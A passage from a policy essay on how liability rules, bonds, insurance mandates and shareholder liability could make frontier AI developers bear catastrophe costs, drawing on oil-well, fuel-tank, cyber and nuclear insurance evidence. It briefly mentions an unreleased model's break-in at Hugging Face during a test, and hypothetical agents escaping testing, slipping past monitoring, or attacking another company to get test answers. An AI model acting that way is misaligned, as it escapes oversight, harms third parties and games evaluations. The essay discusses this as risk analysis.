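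Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the share of operators going out of business that year from a normal level of about 10% to about 16%. Among the smallest fifth of companies, 28% left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth, whose rate hardly differed from the year before. Output from the smallest 80% of companies fell by about 5% when they became subject to the rule, while licence renewals in other years had no measurable effect. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks the social costs of that production may have exceeded its benefits.

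Companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the change and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter, with most of the improvement among small drillers. Well blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69% relative to the number of active rigs. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the fall was still 51%.

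The orphan-well result is the most convincing because it compares departing companies that had posted bonds with those that had not. The figures for violations and blowouts come from comparing the whole state before and after the law passed in June 2001, although companies did not have to comply until months later. They may have improved early to get a better price, but other changes could have contributed. Boomhower also could not reliably match every blowout to a company, so it is unclear from the blowout data whether small drillers caused the improvement.

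Both of Shavell's effects seem to be present. The rule drove out companies whose activity may not have been worth its risk, and those that remained took more care. The use of surety bonds may have helped. The issuer of a surety bond pays if the company does not, but unlike an ordinary liability insurer, it can then claim the money back from the company, so the company's own assets stay at risk.

### Insurance for underground fuel tanks

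A study of petrol stations in the Midwest shows how much the pricing of required cover matters. From 1988, US federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund that provided this cover for a flat fee, typically $100 a tank per year, with most of the cost paid by a tax on fuel. An owner with a rusting 30-year-old tank paid the same fee as one with a new double-walled tank.

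By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995. Private insurers charged according to risk. One large insurer's annual premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for an old single-walled one. Another insurer refused to cover the oldest systems.

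*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in the three states before and after the change.

| State | Cover after 1995 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
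| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal technical standards were tightening, but Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 per 100 facilities more than Illinois's, a difference of nearly a quarter of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the extra decline prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. Stations did not close faster in Michigan than elsewhere. About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open and got rid of more of their old tanks, and the other half from the closure of stations that were especially likely to leak.

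Michigan started with the oldest tanks and the most leaks, so it had more room to improve. It was also the only state that changed, and the study's margins of error account for mistakes in recording leaks but not for other events in Michigan at the same time. Owners with private insurance might also have left leaks unreported to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because the fine for failing to report a suspected leak was $11,000 a day and buyers routinely tested the soil before purchasing a station.

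The same duty to have cover applied in all three states, so the study does not measure the effect of compulsory insurance itself. It does suggest that a duty to insure has much less effect when everyone pays the same price. The private insurers could use a tank's age and construction, which are easy to check and predict leaks well. An AI insurer would need comparable indicators, and it is not yet clear that it would have them.

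This evidence and the Texas results support insurance rules for industries with many small companies and frequent accidents. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that such rules can work where fines do not, because a small company can escape a fine by going bankrupt but has to pay its premium before any accident happens. But frontier AI has few developers and no record of catastrophic accidents. The potential losses are also much larger. A $250,000 bond can cover plugging several wells, while the largest insurance policy on the market would cover a fifth of a $100 billion disaster.

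### When an AI developer should need cover

A capital or insurance requirement has to apply before a model can harm third parties. One that began only at release would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model. Weil has proposed insurance requirements for both the training and the deployment of advanced systems. California already has a similar rule for self-driving cars, under which a manufacturer needs $5 million of insurance, a bond or proof that it can insure itself before it tests a car on a public road.

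The start of training is the earliest practical point to require capital or insurance, and a requirement then would cover a model that escapes or is stolen before release. Nobody knows at that point what the model will be able to do, so a legislature could base the requirement on the amount of computing used for training instead. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied its safety duties to models that needed more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million of computing to train.

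The required sum could then rise in stages. A developer might need modest cover to begin a large training run, more before it tests hacking agents with their safeguards off or gives agents wide access to its own systems, and the most before release. The developer and its insurer would know more about the model at each stage.

But if the required sum depended on the dangers that tests revealed, developers would have a reason to test less. The law could remove that reason by requiring the highest sum unless tests showed that the model was safe enough for a lower one.

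Someone could misuse published weights years after their release, and many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. The developer of an open model would therefore have to stay insured for years or set money aside at the start.

A developer might also sell a risky model to a company with less to lose. Something similar happens with oil wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that low-value wells tend to pass to low-value companies, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. A requirement that applied to whoever held the model's weights would make the buyer secure capital or insurance before taking them over. It would also apply to a subsidiary that a wealthy parent had deliberately left with few assets.

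### How large the sum should be

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for harm and require them to insure against that liability. Liability would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for economic loss or property damage. The Commission left the insurance requirement out of the AI Liability Directive it proposed in 2022. The Parliament's caps might suit a delivery robot, but they would make almost no difference to a frontier developer's decisions.

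The government would do better to start from the accident it wants to prevent and the precautions it wants developers to take. In the $100 billion illustration, a requirement just above $40 billion is enough to make the safety programme worth buying under strict liability. A higher figure would also discourage more of the releases that are not worth their risk. But the threshold varies by precaution, and nobody has reliable estimates of the probabilities.

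The required sum should reflect harm to third parties but not to customers. Shavell (2002), in *Minimum Asset Requirements*, argues that an asset rule is generally undesirable when a company's only victims are its own customers. Customers can protect themselves in a way that third parties cannot. They pay more to deal with a company that can compensate them, so well-funded companies have a reason to publish their accounts, and customers come to distrust companies that don't.

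Legislators also have to keep the required amount up to date. The federal minimum for an oil and gas lease on public land was $10,000 for decades, and Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2025) blames the failure of the old bonds partly on minimums that had not been adjusted for inflation since the 1950s and 1960s. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes companies that saw little reason to plug wells to recover such small bonds and left the wells behind in bankruptcy. Even in Texas, the improvement did not solve the problem for good, and Trey Cowan, an energy finance analyst, finds that taxpayers are bearing a growing share of the cost of orphan wells.

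The government eventually raised the federal minimum bond to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state. It can also demand more from an operator with a history of violations, as Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) notes. AI changes much faster than oil drilling, so a fixed sum could become obsolete within a year or two. Letting a regulator adjust the amount would be more useful than setting it in a statute.

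The richest developers could satisfy most requirements without changing anything. In Shavell's model, a company that already has the required assets buys no insurance. Alphabet, for example, could meet a $20 billion requirement many times over from its own assets, so no insurer would examine its safety practices. If the law is meant to bring in an insurer's scrutiny, it has to make even rich developers buy a policy, which is closer to what Trout proposes. If it is meant to ensure that money is available after an accident, it has to say which assets count, because a high share price might not last through the accident as cash in a trust would.

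### Small companies and universities

In Texas, most of the companies that left were small, and a similar rule for AI would probably drive out mostly small developers too. That may be desirable if they are taking risks they cannot pay for. But Texan production moved to larger companies with better records, and the largest AI developers are not necessarily the safest. A rule that only a few companies could meet would also protect them from competitors.

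Setting aside capital can make a small company less safe. In Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule* (2025), a Wyoming oil operator said that the higher federal bonds would leave it with less cash for plugging wells. An AI start-up could likewise have to hold in reserve money that it would have spent on its safety team. Insurance ties up much less money than an asset minimum does, and a start-up with a valuable product could ask its investors to pay the premium. However, an insurer may refuse to cover the start-up, as some did with the oldest fuel tanks. The rule is working if the insurer refuses because the danger is real, but an insurer might also refuse because it does not understand the technology.

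Universities and non-profit groups have a harder problem, because much of the value of their research goes to other people and they cannot borrow against that value to pay a premium. Like Shavell's driver, they may have to give up an activity worth more than the risk it creates.

Exempting developers below a computing or cost threshold from these requirements would spare most universities, because few can spend $100 million on training a model. The exemption would become less safe over time, as the same money bought more dangerous capabilities. A research group that published model weights able to help someone build a weapon would create the same risk as a company that did so, whatever its budget. Exempting only models that lack such capabilities would target the risk better, but it would require testing them.

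The government could instead subsidise insurance for useful research, but some subsidies weaken the incentive to reduce risk. Michigan's old fund offered cheap cover to everyone, which gave them little reason to replace a leaking tank. A university would still gain from choosing a safer experiment if it received a fixed grant towards a premium based on its own risk and could keep whatever it did not spend.

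## Whether insurers can price and reduce frontier AI risk

An insurer can charge a developer less for choosing a safer experiment only if it can tell that the experiment is safer. Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers can do this. In 2012, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can work as private regulators, because they have to assess risks, decide which precautions are worthwhile and monitor their customers' behaviour. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz disputed this in 2022. Sceptics point to insurers that charge too little to win customers, or that help customers comply only on paper and hide damaging information.

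### What insurers can do

Trout lists the tools insurers use. They can charge riskier customers more and make every customer pay the first part of a loss, called a deductible. They can inspect a factory or install a device that records how someone drives. They can refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard, or refuse a claim if the company broke the terms of its policy. Some also pay for safety research. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

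Insurers reduce risk to make money. According to a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, lower risks allow cheaper premiums, which attract customers, and an insurer that has already sold a policy gains from every accident it prevents. Competition weakens these incentives, because if one insurer spends heavily on making a company safer, a rival can offer that company a lower price the following year.

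Liability insurers also have a reason to prevent accidents only if the law holds developers liable for them. If a developer would owe third parties nothing after an accident, its insurer would have nothing to pay. Researchers made this point in comments, published by the Institute for Law & AI, on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which had suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

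An insurer saves money whenever its customer avoids paying damages, even when someone was hurt. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that cyber insurers may avoid collecting detailed records of an attack, because victims' lawyers could obtain the records and use them against the customer. Trout thinks strict liability would reduce this problem, because hiding evidence of carelessness helps less when the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness.

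### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance also creates moral hazard, so Trout judges it by whether the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes. Those efforts can do so only if something was leading the company to take too little care before it was insured.

In the $100 billion illustration, this could happen even at a developer that can pay in full. The $200 million safety programme would save such a developer $500 million in expected liability, so the programme is worth buying. But suppose the founder is overconfident and puts the chance of an accident at 0.1% instead of 1%. Halving that chance would then seem to be worth only $50 million, and the founder would turn the programme down.

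Now suppose the law makes the developer buy $20 billion of cover. The developer then has only $80 billion left to lose, so the programme seems to be worth $40 million and the founder has slightly less reason to buy it. If the insurer judges the risk correctly and refuses to sell the policy without the programme, the accident becomes half as likely. If the insurer requires nothing, the only effect on safety is moral hazard, because the founder's incentive to buy the programme is weaker.

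Trout believes frontier developers have several reasons to take too little care besides a shortage of money. They are racing for a market where being first may be very valuable. Safety research helps their rivals as well as the company that pays for it. A disaster at one developer could turn the public against all of them, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned the public against American nuclear power, but the careless company would bear only part of that harm. Start-up founders also tend to be optimists. Trout expects these problems to matter most for rare catastrophes, because customers already punish everyday faults such as made-up answers.

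The evidence that developers spend too little on preventing catastrophes is mostly indirect. Trout cites press reports of hurried safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband a team that worked on controlling future systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence makes underspending plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

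Insurers would also have to judge catastrophic risks better than developers do. Trout argues that insurers learn to do this through their work, and that regulators force them to plan for rare disasters. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the next year.

Trout works for an AI insurer, which is a reason for some caution about this argument. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which Trout wrote with two of the company's founders, Dattani and Kvist, compares AI cover to the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia. However, the company did not fund Trout's longer study, which finds little reason to require anyone to buy cover for small and medium-sized accidents, even though AI insurance start-ups mostly sell that kind of cover.

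### The market in late 2026

Frontier developers already hold policies that might pay for some accidents. Technology errors and omissions insurance may cover a customer's lawsuit over a faulty product, such as an agent that put a bug in the customer's software. General liability insurance may cover injuries or property damage caused by an agent built into a machine. A few cyber policies might cover a developer whose agent made a data breach worse. The break-in at Hugging Face would be a poor fit for any of these policies, since Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test and nobody was injured.

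Few of these policies mention AI, so an insurer and its customer can disagree about whether a claim is valid. American courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. But Trout is nearly certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover many of the worst accidents.

Insurers have started to respond to the uncertainty by excluding AI from coverage. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes standard exclusions for generative AI that Verisk wrote and that took effect in January 2026. Any American insurer that uses Verisk's policy forms can adopt them. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion that bars claims over the use, deployment or development of AI. A policy with that clause would cover very little for a company whose whole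 business is AI.

In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude AI. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, and most customers hadn't checked theirs. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to sell insurers evidence about AI risk, says insurers are removing cover faster than they are adding it.

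A few specialists, by contrast, do insure AI risks. Armilla offers up to $25 million of AI liability cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million and ties its policies to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Testudo began selling policies in January 2026. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has backed AI companies' promises to customers about how well a model will perform.

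Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 threats, from made-up answers to rogue agents. They judged that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's public materials covered 44 of the threats, more than any other product's did. These counts reflect what insurers advertise and don't show what they would pay after an accident. None of the products covered an insurer against one widely used model failing at many of the insurer's customers at once.

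These sums would cover only a tiny share of the losses from a catastrophe. A $50 million policy would pay for 0.05% of a $100 billion accident. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses some uncapped promises to reimburse others, as well as rising costs for insuring its directors and officers.

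In principle, a developer could buy much more insurance. The largest liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, pay up to a few billion dollars, and some companies hold several policies. Trout's limit of about $20 billion is based on this. American property and liability insurers together have a surplus of around $1.1 trillion, but they need it for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they cover.

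In September 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed that the government help the AI insurance market grow. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, reports that regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. Allen calls this trend "regulating by withdrawal" and wants insurance to speed up AI adoption. Expanding cover for that purpose can conflict with safety, as happened with Michigan's flat-rate cover for fuel tanks.

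### What happened with cyber insurance

American officials once had similar hopes for cyber insurance. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. It expected insurers to learn from past claims which safeguards worked and to offer discounts for them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the market grew but did little to make computer systems safer.

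For cyber insurers, last year's claims were an unreliable guide to next year's, because companies kept many attacks quiet and attackers changed their methods. Insurers also found it hard to tell how secure a customer was, since most sent out long questionnaires instead of testing the customer's systems. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, even if it had left this switched off on some old accounts. Most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company could expect to pay the same premium after improving its security.

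Other writers are more positive. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, credits cyber insurers with raising standards at many companies. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* links insurers' caution in the 2010s to the spread of multi-factor authentication. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes demand such safeguards, so the disagreement is about whether customers suffered fewer attacks as a result. Settling that would take a comparison like the one between Michigan's petrol stations and those in neighbouring states.

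Some of the reasons for failure apply less to frontier AI. A cyber insurer with thousands of small customers cannot afford to send engineers to each one, but a frontier AI insurer would have only a few customers with very large policies. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies above about $100 million.

Even engineers inside a laboratory cannot check for safeguards that nobody has yet worked out. Kenneally says standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is right, insurers cannot simply reuse their existing checklists. Schwarcz and Wolff also point out that developers are not confident they can make their systems fully safe.

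### American Nuclear Insurers

Trout's main counter-example is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that covers harm to the public from nuclear plants. Before 1957, power companies largely refused to build plants because they could not get affordable cover. Congress then made insurance compulsory and committed the government to covering larger losses, and insurers formed the pool in return.

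The pool employs nuclear engineers who inspect each plant and give it a score called the Engineering Rating Factor. A bad score can add a surcharge to the plant's premium. The scores correlate with reports from the federal nuclear regulator and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private, which suggests that the inspectors detect real differences between plants. Schwarcz and Wolff say most cyber insurers cannot detect such differences between their customers.

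Trout also argues that nuclear insurers estimated the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers seemed to expect one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A 1975 government report had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

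This is weaker evidence of insurers' foresight than it seems. The 1981 study came two years after Three Mile Island, when American reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years, so the premiums may already have reflected that accident. Premiums also include the insurer's costs and a margin for uncertainty, which would make the implied risk higher than the insurer's own estimate. American reactors have since run for thousands of reactor-years without another meltdown, which puts the long-run record between the two estimates, though plants have also become safer.

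The Three Mile Island accident counts against Trout's argument, because American Nuclear Insurers already covered the plant, though nobody knows how many accidents the insurer's inspections prevented elsewhere. After the 1979 accident, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They later linked it to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. The mutual accepts only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to help set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry regulating itself.

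The nuclear example may not carry over to AI liability. The nuclear mutual mainly covers damage to its members' own plants, so members save money only by having fewer or smaller accidents. A mutual that covered AI developers' liability to other people could also save money by fighting their claims. The federal regulator can revoke a plant's licence, too, so it is hard to say how much of the plants' improvement came from insurers. And a reactor stays much the same for decades, which gives an inspector time to learn its weaknesses, whereas a developer may replace a model within months.

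### How to price a disaster with no history

Insurers normally base prices on past losses. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the lack of such data the central difficulty in insuring AI. The alternative is to model how an accident would happen and estimate each step, as insurers do for hurricanes and terrorist attacks. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout predicted that insurers of catastrophic AI risks would have to do this because they could not wait for claims.

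Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer sees a 10% chance that an agent escapes during a year of testing, a 20% chance that monitoring then misses it, and a 5% chance that an undetected escape causes a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 0.1%. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 2.7%, so a price based on this model would be little better than a guess. The insurer could still use the model to estimate roughly what proportion of the risk better monitoring would remove.

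Trout compares how insurers have dealt with four other kinds of catastrophe.

| Risk | How insurers treated it beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Recognised the danger, inspected plants and limited how much they would pay | The business has been profitable |
| Cyberattacks | Expected large attacks but excluded some of the worst | Claims took only 32% of premiums in 2017 despite the $3 billion NotPetya attack, but losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 |
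| Pandemics | Life insurers modelled extra deaths; business interruption insurers did not foresee long lockdowns | Life insurers coped with COVID-19, while business interruption insurers lost heavily |
| Terrorism | Usually included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost | The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold |

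Trout concludes that insurers handle recognised dangers fairly well, even when they cannot measure them precisely, but handle dangers they have not thought of badly. Simply identifying a threat can therefore help insurers a great deal. Developers and legislators have already named several AI threats, including assistance with biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

The two groups are easier to tell apart afterwards than beforehand. Terrorists had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars before 2001, yet American insurers barely reacted. Trout blames the cyber losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which insurers had not connected with hacking. But Schwarcz and Wolff describe an unexpected surge in ransomware claims that began in 2019, before the pandemic, in a business insurers had been studying for years. An AI insurer might likewise foresee that agents could escape,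 but not that they would attack another company to find the answers to a test.

The nuclear and cyber insurers also did well partly because they limited what they would pay. Their profits show that they collected enough to cover the claims they accepted, but not that insurers could price an unlimited catastrophe or that cyber insurers could tell careful customers from careless ones, as Trout acknowledges.

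Frontier AI is also hard to insure because there are so few developers to cover. An insurer with a million drivers can predict its total claims fairly accurately. Suppose it instead covers five developers for $2 billion each, and each has a 1% chance of a catastrophe in any year. Premiums equal to the expected loss would total $100 million a year, so collecting enough for one claim would take 20 years. The insurer must therefore hold large reserves from other sources or charge much more than the expected loss. American Nuclear Insurers copes with having few customers partly because its monopoly lets it recover a large loss from many years of future premiums.

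The losses may also occur at the same time. Leung and colleagues quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who warned that insurers could absorb one very large AI loss but not a mistake by a single AI provider that harms many customers at once. AI Frontiers suggests catastrophe bonds as a backstop. Investors in these bonds receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry, but investors, like insurers, would need an estimate of the risk.

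### Trout's proposed mandate

Trout does not expect developers to buy catastrophe cover voluntarily, and thinks a badly designed law would achieve little. If a law required many AI companies to hold about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would compete for their business, use claims as they came in to work out what to charge, and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it.

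Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophic harms. Each would need around $2 billion of cover or more, from an insurer with a strong financial rating. The policy could not exclude biological weapons or infrastructure failures. Developers could not use a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Alphabet and Microsoft both have captives, and if the law allowed their use, a developer could meet the requirement without any outsider examining its safety practices.

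No ordinary insurer is likely to sell such a policy. Insurers told Trout that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at an annual price of 6% to 10% of the limit, whereas cyber cover typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5%. Trout expects the market to fail above about $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual and, if they did not, make insurance companies form a pool like American Nuclear Insurers. Either would probably have a monopoly, so no rivals would benefit from its safety research.

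At a premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or just over 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic could easily afford that, but the price would do little to change its behaviour. In the $100 billion illustration, if the premium fell in line with the risk, adopting the $200 million safety programme would save the developer $100 million a year. That would cover only half the cost of the programme if the developer had to buy it again every year. The mandate would have to reduce risk mainly through inspections and conditions of cover.

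The insurer would also have no financial reason to prioritize preventing a $10 trillion accident over a $10 billion one, because it would lose its policy limit of $2 billion either way. Trout expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce the chance of the worst ones too. That seems right for measures such as containing agents during tests, but less so for precautions that only matter once a system is far more capable.

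A mutual insurer owned by AI developers could borrow engineers from its members, and each member would want the others to be careful because it would share their losses. But if all the members were in a hurry, they could agree to require few precautions of one another. A pool of insurance companies would be more independent of the developers but would know less about AI. Trout prefers the mutual because mutuals have the better record of preventing losses, but that record comes from industries whose members were not racing to build a new technology.

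### Pricing, lobbying and regulation

Schwarcz and Wolff's objection about pricing applies to this mandate too. Trout concedes that an insurer would struggle to tell how much safer one developer is than another, but argues that it could still require particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. Trout adds that even a crude premium would discourage developers from too much risky activity. It would do so only if it rose with each training run or release, because a flat fee of $200 million a year would not affect a developer's decision about one more model.

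Another worry is that the insurer would lobby for weaker liability laws. Trout answers that victims' lawyers lobby too, that courts may award more when a defendant has insurance, and that a study of American tort reforms found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. But those reforms date mostly from the 1970s and 1980s and affected many industries. A mutual owned by some of the world's richest companies could lobby more effectively.

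A monopoly insurer might also resist higher standards. Courts give industry custom so much weight in negligence cases that an insurer covering the whole industry could reduce claims by keeping normal practice undemanding. Trout recommends strict liability partly because of this danger. The mandate is therefore riskier under existing American law, which relies mainly on negligence, than it would be alongside a bill such as Trahan's.

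Finally, governments might rely on insurers and neglect regulation. Schwarcz and Wolff think this happened with cybersecurity, where a decade passed between the 2012 meeting and the federal law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks. They want governments to require AI audits, tests and incident reports now. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) discusses California's SB 53, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards but caps financial penalties at $1 million.

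Trout replies that private and public rules can support each other. Airbags became compulsory after insurers lobbied for them, and the threat of government action helps keep the nuclear industry's own inspectors strict. Both positions are compatible with requiring developers to report accidents and near-accidents. AI insurers need these records, but developers have strong reasons to keep them private, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect that only regulators will make developers share them. Reporting rules would therefore be worth having before an insurance mandate, and would remain useful if the mandate failed.

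## Making parents, investors, rivals or the state pay

Private insurers could cover only a fraction of a $100 billion accident, but a start-up developer may have a wealthy parent company, investors worth trillions of dollars or competitors with more cash, and a government can tax and borrow. Making any of them pay would help victims, but it would not necessarily make the developer more careful, because their money adds nothing to what the developer can lose.

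### When courts disregard the company

American courts occasionally make shareholders pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They rarely do so only because the company lacked capital. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi ran over a pedestrian. The owner had divided a fleet among ten companies with two cabs each, and each cab carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the state required. New York's highest court would not hold the owner liable just because each company had so little.

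The practice continued after the case. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) reports that taxi and livery accidents in New York City rose by 41% in the 1990s and that many victims won in court but could not collect. A taxi's most valuable asset was its licence, worth about $275,000, but owners had often borrowed so much against it that little was left for victims. An AI developer could do the same by moving dangerous work into a subsidiary and borrowing against its chips.

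In *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, Millon proposes taking limited liability away from owners who fail to provide reasonable insurance or reserves to compensate the people their company is likely to injure. This would deal with deliberate thin capitalisation, where owners keep too little money in the company to pay claims. It would do less about catastrophes, because a court would have to decide how much money is reasonable for a danger nobody can fully insure.

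The evidence is strongest for making parent companies liable. Akey and Appel found that subsidiaries' plants did less to prevent pollution after the *Bestfoods* ruling gave parents more protection from liability, so removing that protection should have the opposite effect. A parent appoints its subsidiary's managers and can order them to buy a safety programme. Victims could also collect compensation from the parent's assets. This matters for developers that belong to larger groups, such as xAI and Google DeepMind, but Anthropic and OpenAI have investors instead of a corporate parent.

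### Making every shareholder liable

Hansmann and Kraakman would abolish limited liability for torts. Each shareholder would owe a share of the unpaid damages proportional to their holding. If a hotel fire left $200 million unpaid, an investor with 5% of the hotel company would owe $10 million. Under the stricter rule for partnerships, victims could demand the whole $200 million from that investor if the other owners had no money. Hansmann and Kraakman prefer the proportional rule because investors would not have to track one another's wealth, so the stock market could work much as it does now.

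Shareholders would try to sell as soon as they heard of an accident. Liability would therefore fall on whoever held the shares when victims filed their claims or when managers realised that claims were very likely, whichever came first. If the company dissolved before either date without a successor, its last shareholders would be liable.

Hansmann and Kraakman expect the rule to affect mostly parent companies and the owners of small firms, but they want it to cover every company. If it covered only wholly owned subsidiaries, a parent could escape it by selling 5% of the shares. If it covered only majority owners, a parent could keep 49% and still control the company. Some of the largest backers of frontier developers hold minority stakes. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, with no voting rights or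 board seat.

The rule would raise a great deal of money. If Anthropic caused $1 trillion of harm and paid $240 billion of it, its shareholders would owe the other $760 billion. If the company had been valued at $1.5 trillion, an investor who had held $10,000 of shares would lose them and owe about $5,100 more. After a $10 trillion accident, the same investor would owe about $65,000. Many people could not pay that, and personal bankruptcy would limit what victims could collect.

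Victims would also have to pursue shareholders in many places. The law professor Janet Cooper Alexander argued that state courts often lack power over shareholders who live elsewhere, though Congress could overcome this with a federal statute. Hansmann and Kraakman responded in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*. LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* proposes instead holding liable whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, which would usually take one lawsuit rather than thousands. But a large investor without control, as Google was in 2025, would then owe nothing.

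Defenders of limited liability point out that few public companies have failed to pay their tort victims. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that limited liability hides how much harm goes unpaid. If a company with $3 billion causes $10 billion of harm, its victims may settle for $2.5 billion because they could never collect more than $3 billion. The shortfall was visible in the case of the asbestos maker Johns-Manville, whose $1.7 billion trust ran out after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims. The remaining claims were worth an estimated $6 billion.

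Hansmann and Kraakman argue that proportional liability would lead managers to take more care, because managers respond to the share price, which would reflect the extra liability. Suppose a safety programme cut the chance of the $10 trillion accident from 0.1% to 0.05%. Under limited liability, the programme would be worth at most $750 million to Anthropic's owners. Proportional liability would add about $4.9 billion to that, if all the shareholders could pay and the market could tell that the programme worked. Critics say that ordinary shareholders cannot influence managers. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that, if so, there is little point in making a public company pay damages at all, since its shareholders bear that cost too.

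Shareholders could evade the rule by giving shares to relatives with few assets, or by lending to the company instead of buying shares. The rule would also make large holdings in dangerous companies less attractive, which could leave those companies with fewer investors powerful enough to challenge their managers.

The closest thing to a test comes from the American hazardous waste industry, where many firms had very little capital in the 1970s. A 1976 law required them to hold assets or insurance, and Superfund later extended liability to some parents, lenders and customers. The industry then shifted towards fewer, larger and better-funded firms, which suggests that wider liability does not always break an industry into small firms. But the 1976 law also required expensive equipment, which favours large firms, and the shift to better-funded firms does not prove that there were fewer leaks.

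### Why making lenders pay can backfire

Pitchford (1995) showed in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* that lender liability can cause more accidents. A lender that may have to pay for an accident charges more for its loan. The borrower then keeps less of its profit if there is no accident, so it has less reason to prevent one.

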